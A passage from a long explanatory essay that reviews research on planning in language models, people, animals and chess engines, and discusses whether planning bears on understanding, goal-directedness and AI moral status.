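Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a test that can be applied to many tasks. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a particular later token and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later token altogether. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token appears, the model is improvising.

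Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the test. Features that promoted "habit" made a difference only at the last word, where they combined the sound of the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". The line is perfectly acceptable, and a reader couldn't tell from its quality that Gemma produced it differently from Haiku.

The researchers also chose 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to add an instruction containing "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1" early on, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

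An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvising tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure it had two competing plans for a formula, one leading to the correct "2" and the other to a minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right formula. So planning doesn't guarantee a good answer, and the later training seems to have improved existing plans more than it created the ability to plan.

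One weakness of the test is that any strong disturbance may lead to a different program, and the later token may then disappear only because the new program doesn't need it. The researchers excluded cases where the output became nonsense or the token had already appeared in the task, which reduces this risk. But a feature can represent several unrelated things, and the disturbance may act through the wrong one. The 13 cases are therefore better evidence for some preparation than for a fully worked-out program.

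### Where a rhyme is stored

Information about a coming rhyme may be present in one place in a model while the model reads it from another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In larger models, the probes could predict the final word of a couplet from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before that word. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

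Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one version into the other. When a patch succeeded, a model that had read "fright" wrote a line ending in "appear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other version's first line when they patched every layer at one position.

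| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others relied on the word they had to rhyme with, even when a probe could also find the rhyme at the line break. This agrees with what Hanna and Ameisen found in smaller Qwen models. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

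In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. When Ma and Rui patched only what these heads carried between the two positions, 57% of lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer. They used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

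Ma and Rui call the line break in Gemma-3-27B a planning site, but their test measures only whether the final rhyme changes. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, such a change is evidence of forward planning. A model could store the sound "-ear" at the line break, write six words without using it, and use it only to choose the seventh. Showing backward planning as well would require evidence that the first six words lead up to the rhyme.

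## Planning and habit in people and animals

Psychologists who want to know whether someone looked ahead have to rely mostly on the person's choices, because they can't patch activity from one person's brain into another's, as Ma and Rui did with language models. A good choice can come from working out the consequences or from a value learned earlier, as with a chess network, so psychologists design tasks in which the two lead to different choices.

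### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the most influential task of this kind. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. In each round, the player first chose between two Tibetan characters. One led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse. On either screen, the player then chose between two more options, each with a different chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning, but the 70% and 30% odds of reaching each screen never changed.

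Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose a player picks the left character, which usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins. A habit learner picks left again, because that choice ended in a reward. A player who uses a model of the task switches to right, because blue now looks better and right is the usual way to get there. If both screens seemed worth 0.5 before and the win raises blue to 0.6, left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and right is worth 0.57. After a common transition and a win, both kinds of player repeat their choice.

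People used both habit and planning. Players were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as expected from habit, but the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as expected from planning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of both methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with habit learning alone.

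Later work has made these percentages harder to interpret. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe criticism that a sophisticated habit can look like planning, and that planning with a wrong model can look like habit. In the first case, a player might learn the rule "after a win on blue, pick right", which produces the switch without any look-ahead. In the second, a player who thinks a rare transition means that the links have swapped will expect left to lead to blue from now on, and will pick left again by looking ahead. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* discusses how each strategy's predictions also change with the structure of the task.

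Players had little incentive to plan, either. In simulations for *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning didn't improve performance on the original task. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how much people plan when planning improves performance.

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular location. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, this activity sweeps forward along the paths it could take, and that the sweeps closely match where it goes next. Guthrie had complained that Tolman's theory of maps didn't explain how the rat gets from thought to action, and the sweeps suggest how a map might guide a choice. But like a probe's predictions, the sweeps alone don't show that the rat uses the information.

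Recordings from people also contain sequences that seem to represent future steps. In the rapid sequences, the steps are 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, while in the slower ones each step takes about 800 milliseconds. Some of this simulation happens when a reward arrives or during rest, not at the moment of choice, so people may do some planning in advance too.

### Searching a few steps, then using a stored value

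Chess engines search to a horizon and apply a static evaluation there. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people do much the same, and called the method "plan until habit". A person who looks k steps ahead values an action at

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit(s′, a′).

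The terms r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the person foresees, and γ is the discount factor. Q_habit is the value the person has learned from past experience for action a′ in s′, the situation where the look-ahead stops. The person acts purely from habit when k = 0 and purely from planning when k is large enough.

The two-step task is too short to test this idea, so Keramati and colleagues added a step. Players made two choices, each with a common result (70%) and a rare one (30%), and reached one of four final pictures. One of these held a point, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving. The table shows the first choice each method gives for the round after a win.

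| Transitions in the winning round | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner who reaches the winning picture through two rare transitions repeats their original choice, because it normally leads to the screen that usually leads to that picture. A player who looks one step ahead has learned only that the screen they reached is valuable, so they switch to the choice that normally leads to that screen.

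Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with one-step look-ahead, and the best-fitting models included no pure habit at the first choice. The group with less time relied more on one-step look-ahead, but a direct comparison of repeated choices showed this difference only after wins.

The stored values were essential because players never earned a point before the final picture. Anyone who looked one step ahead and ignored what came later would have rated both options at zero.

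*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* extends the theory to how far a person should search. More search is worthwhile only if it might improve the choice by enough to justify the time. The theory predicts that as stored values become more accurate with experience, people search less deeply and shift gradually from planning to habit.

### Losses that stop the search

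Alpha-beta pruning skips only lines that can't change the result. People prune less safely, as Huys, Eshel and colleagues found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012). Their 46 volunteers learned to move between six boxes, each with two exits. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140, and a few had a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In each round, a player started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Half the time, players had to enter their last few moves all at once, which forced them to think ahead.

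In the group with losses of 70, one three-move sequence lost 70, then lost 20, then won 140, for a total of +50. The best sequence that avoided the large loss totalled −20. Players generally accepted the loss when they had only these three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

Huys and colleagues concluded that people tend to prune a line, meaning they stop evaluating it, once it reaches a large loss. A chess player who always did this would never find a queen sacrifice that forces mate. A model that searched every line to the end matched 77% of players' choices. The best model, which was more likely to stop after large losses and also gave extra weight to boxes that had paid well before, matched 91%. Players treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but this didn't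 explain the pruning. They also didn't prune less when pruning cost them money.

The experiment by Huys and colleagues does not support the plan-until-habit account. Adding stored values at the points where people stopped searching did not improve their model. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict, since every move in this one had an immediate payoff, so a player who stopped searching early still had payoffs to compare.

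Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) later used a similar task in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* and found that people developed their own favourite sequences of moves for reaching subgoals. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015) explain in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* that players often divided the problem into pieces ending with the 140-point win, and reused pieces they remembered. From one starting box, the best five-move sequence earned 70 points but included three 70-point losses. Players most often chose a sequence that earned 60 points, the second-best result.

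### Do stronger players search deeper?

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He proposed that strong players build a tree of moves and go deeper into it each time they return to it. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the players' accounts showed no differences between stronger and weaker players. When de Groot asked them to memorise positions, however, stronger players put more pieces back correctly. William Chase and Herbert Simon later added scrambled positions and found that players reconstructed legal positions better than scrambled ones. They suggested that players remember a position as a set of familiar patterns.

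In terms of engines, these results suggest that masters have a better evaluation function, or a better sense of which moves to examine, rather than a deeper search. Psychologists still dispute this. In some experiments, time pressure or counting backwards harmed experts' play more than novices', which would be expected if experts relied more on search. One compromise is that novices become experts by searching more deeply, then become grandmasters by getting better at recognising patterns.

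Individual chess players are hard to model, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 10^16 unfinished positions.

Their model of a human player is built like a small chess engine. It scores a position by counting patterns and multiplying each count by a weight, much as Shannon's formula does. It then repeatedly extends the line of play that looks best for both sides. It also drops unpromising moves, adds random errors to its scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Fitted to 40 people, it predicted 41% of their moves in games left out of the fitting. Its search also partly predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at. Versions without a search tree matched people's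 choices less well.

Another 30 people then played five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The weights people gave the patterns didn't improve. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, planning also deepened with experience, but their weights improved too, perhaps because they started with worse ones.

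Planning depth here means the length of the principal variation in the fitted model, which was typically four to six plies, more than players said they looked ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the later moves in such a line are only loosely planned, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. The increase with practice is therefore better supported than the exact depth. When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds per move, people searched deeper but also overlooked more, and they played no better.

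In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the study as part of the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search. In this game, practice improved both search and attention to patterns.

### Ravens choosing tools for later

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens can plan for tool use and bartering. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes their experiments in detail. The ravens first learned to get food by putting a stone into an apparatus and by giving a bottle cap to a person. They also handled other objects that never earned them a reward.

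In the test, a raven chose between one useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in another experiment, before it could use the object it chose. In some trials, the options also included a small piece of food. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had run similar tests with orangutans and bonobos, which had to choose a tool as long as 14 hours before they could use it.

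Lind simulated both studies with a learner that never looks ahead. It stores a value v(S→B) for doing B when it perceives S, and a value w(S) for perceiving S at all. If doing B in S leads to S′, the stored values change by

Δv(S→B) = α_v [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)],

where u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, such as the value of food, and the two α's set the speed of learning. Animal trainers rely on the second equation when they use a clicker. After a rabbit has heard many clicks just before being fed, the click itself becomes rewarding.

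Suppose food is worth 10, both α's are 0.5, and all stored values start at zero. In the first training trial, the raven picks up the stone, reaches the apparatus, puts the stone in and eats. The apparatus now has a value of 5, but picking up the stone is still worth 0, because the apparatus had no value when the raven reached it. In the second trial, picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, which is now worth 5, so the value of picking up the stone rises to 2.5. After the third trial, it rises to 5. When the test begins, the simulated raven usually takes the stone because that action has the highest stored value. It will also prefer the stone to a small piece of food if the food is worth less, which looks like self-control.

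The length of the delay doesn't affect this choice, because the raven learned the value during training. Lind's simulations reproduced key patterns in both studies, and he concluded that one can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the results.

Those who think ravens have foresight can reply that a possible explanation isn't necessarily the true one. They can also point out that ravens don't normally use tools or barter in the wild, so a specialised instinct is unlikely to explain their choices. This is a good reply to sceptics who discounted earlier evidence from jays and chickadees because those birds store food and may have specialised memories for it. It is a weaker reply to Lind, whose learner can attach value to any object that leads to food.

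Changing what the reward is worth would be a better test than lengthening the delay. Daw and colleagues cite such experiments as evidence that animals sometimes choose actions for their outcomes. Typically, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter later makes that food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, the old value of pressing can't explain the change. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a model-free learner has to experience the new consequences of its actions before it adjusts. The chess program with stored scores had the same weakness when the value of a queen changed.

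Researchers could test ravens in this way by letting them discover, with no stones around, that the apparatus no longer gives food. In Lind's model, the value of the apparatus would fall but the value of picking up a stone would not, so the simulated raven would still take the stone the next time it had a choice. A raven that foresaw that the apparatus would give no food would have no reason to take the stone.

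### The parity argument

The experiments with people suggest an argument in defence of chess engines:

1. People often choose by looking a few steps ahead and judging the situation they reach by a stored value.
2. A chess engine chooses in the same way.
3. Therefore, if the engine isn't planning, people aren't planning either when they choose like this.

The first premise has reasonable support, but the evidence comes largely from models fitted to people's choices, and different computations can produce the same choices. Thinking times and eye movements in four-in-a-row make it more likely that people really do search, but the pruning experiments showed no sign of stored values where the search stopped.

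People hardly ever look ahead to the final outcome of a decision. Someone choosing a university imagines a few years of study and perhaps a first job, then relies on a general sense of whether that would be a good position to be in. One could say that a decision made this way isn't planned, and conclude that people plan much less than we suppose, but then only people solving very small problems would ever plan.

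A more promising reply is that people, unlike a basic engine, also divide problems into subgoals, as Huys's volunteers did. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe evidence that people also simplify a problem before they plan, keeping only the details that matter, which a basic engine doesn't do either. But these methods are ways to make a search manageable, and someone who solved a small puzzle without subgoals would still have planned the solution.

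People can also give reasons for their choices. De Groot's players could talk through how they chose a move, while an engine outputs a sequence of moves and a score. This difference matters if a plan is an idea with a reason behind it, but less if planning means simulating and comparing options, since the four-in-a-row players seem to have searched deeper than they reported.

The largest difference is commitment, which none of these experiments measured. Huys's volunteers started each round from a random box, so they had no earlier plan to keep to, and Keramati's had at most two seconds for each choice. Bratman's traveller, however, settles on a Sunday flight and arranges the rest of the week around it. The parity argument is therefore strong if "planning" means looking ahead, but weak if it means having a plan that lasts. A student who decides to finish a thesis by June has a lasting plan,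 which an ordinary engine lacks, even if the look-ahead behind the decision worked exactly as an engine's does.

The same standard also applies to choices made without look-ahead. A commuter who picks up the car keys by habit is doing what Lind's simulated raven does with the stone, and isn't planning at that moment in the sense of simulating options and comparing them. But unlike the simulated raven, the commuter may well have a plan to drive to work.

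## What planning does and does not show about understanding

The assumption that planning and understanding go together is weaker than either side supposes in arguments about whether chess engines plan. People in these arguments often care more about whether an engine understands chess. Some argue that it understands nothing because it doesn't plan. Others argue that it plans and so must understand, and a few go on to ask whether anyone could wrong it.

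### "It only picks the highest score"

The dismissive argument goes:

1. A chess engine only picks the move with the highest score.
2. Picking the highest score is not planning.
3. Whatever does not plan does not understand.
4. Therefore a chess engine does not understand chess.

The word "only" can be read in two ways, and neither makes both premises true. If it means that the engine chooses without first working out any consequences, the first premise is false of any engine that searches. If it means that the engine has no other rule for its final choice, the second premise is false, because an ideally rational planner has no other rule either.

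If a plan is a lasting commitment, ordinary engines don't plan, because they commit to nothing. But on that definition it is hard to believe that understanding requires planning, since a commentator can understand a game without being committed to any move in it.

After Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many commentators complained that it searched "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that this was a bad objection, because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose that much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. We call this insight because the right comparison just occurs to them. We would call a computer that did the same thing blind, because we could watch it work through the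 list.

McDermott still thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He called it "a little bit" intelligent, and wrote that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. An aeroplane flies if it stays in the air under control, whatever keeps it there. The comparison assumes that thinking is also independent of method, which his opponents would dispute. Thinking may be more like adding up, which depends on how someone gets the answer.

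The claim that whatever doesn't plan doesn't understand is the weakest part of the argument. A grandmaster walking past a board may see at once that an endgame is a draw, without working out a line or having a move to choose. Machines can also play well without tree search. Jenner and colleagues mention a program on Lichess that used only Leela's policy network and reached ratings above 2,600 in faster games. Neither example is quite conclusive, because the grandmaster's brain and the network may both look ahead in ways nobody sees. A historian who understands why an army lost a battle in 1415 is a clearer example of understanding without planning, because there is nothing left to plan.

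### Symbols and lookup tables

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) denied that engines understand chess, for a reason that doesn't depend on whether they plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment he published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. The people outside think there is a Chinese speaker in the room, but Searle doesn't understand any Chinese.

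In *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 article in The New York Review of Books, Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue. A man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes other symbols back. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, but he still understands nothing about chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess just by running a chess program.

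Searle knew how Deep Blue's search worked, and mentioned that it examined 200 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 factors. A better planner would not have changed his mind. The man in the room could instead follow the instructions of PARADISE, which produced explicit plans and tested them, and he would learn no more about chess. If Searle's argument works, it shows that planning by a computer is never enough for understanding, not that engines fail to understand because they don't plan.

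Searle was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil objected that the man is only one part of the system, equivalent to a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle answered that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean.

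This answer is less convincing for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for rain refers to something outside the language, and plausibly nobody could discover what it refers to by shuffling characters. A chess bishop is little more than whatever moves by the bishop's rules, so its symbol has less to refer to beyond its role in the game. Searle says that Deep Blue's symbols could equally well represent baseball plays or dance steps, but this would work only if the dance had exactly the structure of chess, and then the dancers would in effect be playing chess. Searle could accept this and still point out that Kasparov was consciously studying the board, and that the right structure alone may not be enough for consciousness.

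*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, discusses the doctrine that intelligence depends on the internal processing that produces behaviour. Block uses a different imaginary machine to argue that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one side sounds like a sensible person. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and replies with the next line. It could converse for an hour without any reasoning, because the programmers did all the reasoning in advance.

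The chess version is a complete table of best moves, which would play perfectly and work nothing out.

Block's example leaves open that a program with the right kind of processing could be intelligent, but Searle held that running a program is never enough by itself. Experiments on whether a chess network looks ahead internally are therefore relevant on Block's view, while Searle would have regarded them as studies of how the program manipulates symbols.

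*Behaviorism and psychologism* does not accept the lesson Block drew. It agrees that his machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processing, shows this. If that is right, careful observers should be able to detect the lack of intelligence from such a machine's behaviour. In chess, they could look for positions in which an engine's score makes no sense to anyone who understands the position.

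### From foresight to understanding

The generous argument goes:

1. A chess engine foresees the consequences of its moves.
2. Choosing by foreseen consequences is planning.
3. Whatever plans understands what it is planning.
4. Whatever understands has a mind, and so may matter morally.
5. Therefore a chess engine may matter morally.

If planning means simulating and comparing, the first two premises are true of an engine that searches. The engine doesn't look ahead to the end, but people don't either. Someone who thinks foreseeing has to be a conscious experience will still reject the argument at the first step.

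The link between planning and understanding is harder to defend. A route finder produces plans in the strictest classical sense, but it doesn't understand why anyone would want to make the journey. It may be fair to say that it understands the road network, but this kind of understanding requires so little that we could conclude little about minds from it.

In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov recalls his shock at a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue, which he at first took as a sign of real understanding. Computers usually gave too much weight to material to make such a move. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later, which in his view explained the sacrifice without any understanding.

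A person who gives up a pawn without seeing how to regain it has to judge that something else, such as an exposed king, makes up for the loss. Deep Blue could make the same move by searching ahead until it found a position where the material was level again. An opponent can't tell from the move alone which of these happened, so a better test of understanding needs positions where no practical amount of search is enough.

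### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side has more material but can't win, because it can't break through the defence. Suppose White has a queen against a bishop, but rows of blocked pawns keep the white pieces out. Every line an engine searches ends with White still having a queen against a bishop, so the engine gives White a winning score however deep it searches.

A person can see that no line of any length works, because every way in is closed and no pawn move will open one. A search has to examine the lines one at a time. It could find a draw under the 50-move rule if it looked far enough, but that draw is 100 plies away, and White can restart the count by moving a pawn.

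Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, tested two of the top engines of the time, Rybka and Houdini, on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual. At search depths from 2 to 20 plies, the scores stayed high but stopped rising after a certain depth, whereas in won positions they normally keep rising with depth. In one fortress with a queen against a bishop, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth. The top engines had all chosen to enter this fortress a few moves earlier by capturing the black queen, although White could have won by leaving the queen alone and slowly manoeuvring the king and knight.

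Guid and Bratko suggested that when a program's score stays flat, it should score every possible move and look for one whose score keeps rising. In one position that looked like a fortress, White could break through by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. On its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend the sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate exact scores for all moves, it ranked the sacrifice first from 17 plies onward. Rybka's flat scores were evidence that it was making no progress, but people had to notice this and change the search.

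Looking further ahead could even make play worse. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position with king and rook against king the same score, 4.92, when it searched four plies or more. Searching ten plies, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that began with a mate in 16 available. With a two-ply search, which didn't have this fault, it won every game from randomly chosen positions.

Neural networks can do better on some fortresses. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela, using one of their networks, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. They later gave a critical position to their largest network, an early Chessformer with 243 million parameters. Without any search, it gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and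 scored the same position at +7. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, although +3 normally means a more than 99% chance of winning.

Stockfish looked much further ahead than the network but misjudged the position, so a system can plan extensively and still fail to grasp what matters. It is less clear whether the network understood the fortress. It was trained on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself using search, and similar positions in those games may simply have tended to end in draws. It also gave the defender a 21.5% chance of losing, which is rather high if it had recognised that the attacker could not break through.

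Another of their positions is better evidence, because it tests whether the network responds to the reason for a move. Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook by pushing a pawn to b4. The network rated this push highest, at 37%. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn from b2, so that the rook could escape, the push fell to 4.8%. The network also rated Black's chances lower, although White had one pawn fewer. A program that had only learned to favour pawn pushes would not react this way. But this is one position, chosen by the people who trained the network, and the newer Leela network that overlooked a mate in one also responded to a pawn that had nothing to do with the mate.

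Deep search can succeed where recognition fails. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested two engines on Plaskett's puzzle, which baffled several grandmasters in 1987 before Mikhail Tal solved it. In the corrected version, White is behind in material but can force mate in 15 by giving up more. Stockfish 14 found the mate after 24 minutes. Leela, with an older network, had not found it after searching 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a tempting capture and 7.4% on the right first move. When Maharaj and colleagues played the right move for it, Leela found the mate after another 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

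Engines have improved since these tests. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692, which is 945 points above the original Stockfish, and version 19 is stronger still. These ratings don't show whether a current engine would recognise the fortress that Stockfish misevaluated against Leela. Fortresses decide few games, so an engine could gain hundreds of points without getting any better at recognising them. Stockfish also still relies on the combination that failed, a fast evaluation and a deep search. The +7 is therefore evidence about the version that produced it, and a newer one might do better.

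Recognising every fortress wouldn't prove understanding either, because a complete table of exact values would also score them all as draws. Another test is whether a program gives equivalent positions the same score. Swapping the colours and turning the board round doesn't change why one side is winning, so it shouldn't change the score. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's scores for pairs of equivalent positions and found cases where they differed. An engine can therefore play better than any person and still score equivalent positions differently. Failing such a test is stronger evidence against understanding than passing it is evidence for it, since a complete table would pass this one too.

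### Does a chess program try to win?

Planning needs a goal, and some people deny that chess engines have one. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to saying that a chess program is "trying to win". After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't bait weak players into mistakes, look for more games to win or react to an illegal move by its opponent. The post accepts that "trying to win" explains the program's choices among legal moves very well. But many other actions in the real world would help it win, and it ignores them all, however good it is at chess. The post calls a system goal-oriented only if a simple description of its goal still predicts its behaviour in the real world.

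The post responded to *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the dangers of AI. The essay had used chess as an example of a machine that keeps pursuing a single goal through a very long game. A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied that the critic was confusing generality with the pursuit of goals, and that chess programs are safe because they can only output chess moves, not because they have no goals.

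The two sides mostly agree about what the program does, but disagree about whether something counts as a goal if the system pursues it only within one small domain. The critic's list of things the program ignores can't settle this, because an honest player also does nothing to win beyond playing good moves. However, the honest player knows that bribery is possible and rejects it, while the program has no way to represent a bribe.

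It is also too strong to say, as the post does, that a chess program doesn't know that the positions it receives come from the same game. Maharaj and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's network receives the positions from the last eight plies and a count of repetitions, so it has some information about the game so far.

In classical planning, a goal can be just a set of positions, such as those in which the opponent is checkmated. An engine can plan for checkmate in this sense without wanting to win the way Kasparov did. The critic has a stronger case against inferring a drive to win in the wider world from single-minded play at the board. Nothing in the training rewards such a drive, and the critic expects that even a language model trained to play chess well would not start wanting to win. The MIRI employee had never heard a colleague claim that enough training would make a chess program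 dangerous.

### Agents that might matter morally

The last step of the generous argument goes from understanding to moral importance. Philosophers who think that planning bears on moral status usually connect the two through agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Some accounts of agency require no planning, while others require much more than look-ahead.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because this kind of training is sensitive to what their outputs are good for. Systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from correct answers, are not. On this view, AlphaZero is an agent, but the ChessBench transformer, which learned to reproduce Stockfish's scores, is not, even when it plays the same moves.

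Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also search ahead with a model of their environment can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. AlphaZero meets this further condition whenever it searches. Stockfish is harder to place. It also searches ahead, using the rules of chess as its model, but its network learned from scored examples rather than through reinforcement learning.

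*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as anything that can model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. An engine does this for every move it searches, and so does the greedy program that looks one ply ahead and loses its queen for a knight. The definition may be useful in science, but if this kind of agency were enough for moral status, the greedy program would have moral status too.

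*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, therefore sets a higher standard. It sets aside thermostats and simple programs that learn noughts and crosses, and asks about "robust agency". Its authors argue that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough to make a system a moral patient, meaning a being that deserves moral consideration for its own sake, and that some AI systems will have it in the near future. They distinguish three levels:

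- Intentional agents pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent what is the case, what ought to be and what to do.
- Reflective agents can also accept or reject their own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Rational agents can also assess whether these are justified, and adopt principles to act on.

An intentional agent might matter morally because, on one leading theory of welfare, a being is better off when its desires are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything. This would explain how people can be made worse off by things they never find out about, or even by things that happen after they die. Long, Sebo and colleagues associate planning, memory and learning with intentional agency. They say that a system with such capacities is more likely to be a robust agent, but not that planning is necessary or sufficient.

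An engine meets part of the lowest standard. It represents the position, ranks possible outcomes and selects a move, which corresponds roughly to what is, what ought to be and what to do. But its choice doesn't persist as an intention that limits later choices. It also can't reflect on its aims. If its formula values a queen at nine pawns, it can't assess during a game whether that value is right.

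Yoshizawa and Kanai give commitment a more central role in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026). They argue that general agency doesn't establish whose interests are at stake when someone changes a system's memories or goals. They look for a "functional self" with four components: the system treats certain states as its own, remembers its past, has a model of itself, and has goals and evaluations. These components must work together to guide what the system does. One of their tests is whether an agent keeps its commitments when nobody is telling it to, even if it has to give something up, and revises them when it has a reason. Such a commitment is close to what Bratman calls a plan. Yoshizawa and Kanai think a system with a well-developed functional self should count as a candidate moral patient while we remain unsure whether it is conscious.

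| Account | What it requires | Does an ordinary engine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency (Butlin) | Learning from rewards, without any planning | AlphaZero does, the ChessBench transformer does not |
| Action for reasons (Butlin) | Learning from rewards, and searching ahead with a model | AlphaZero does, Stockfish meets only the second condition |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | Modelling the outcomes of possible actions | Yes, even at one ply |
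| Intentional agency (Long, Sebo and colleagues) | Beliefs, desires and intentions that work together | In part, since it has no lasting intentions |
| Reflective agency (Long, Sebo and colleagues) | Accepting or rejecting its own aims | No |
| Rational agency (Long, Sebo and colleagues) | Judging whether its aims and actions are justified | No |
| Functional self (Yoshizawa and Kanai) | Goals tied to a remembered past and a model of itself | No |

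More search won't help an engine with the last three, because a chess search forty plies deep doesn't involve any reasoning about the engine itself. Language-model agents that store memories and revise their own goals are more serious candidates, and Long, Sebo and colleagues discuss several. They say the chance that such systems are robust agents is realistic enough to start preparing for, but they don't claim that any of them is one.

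### The objection from sentience

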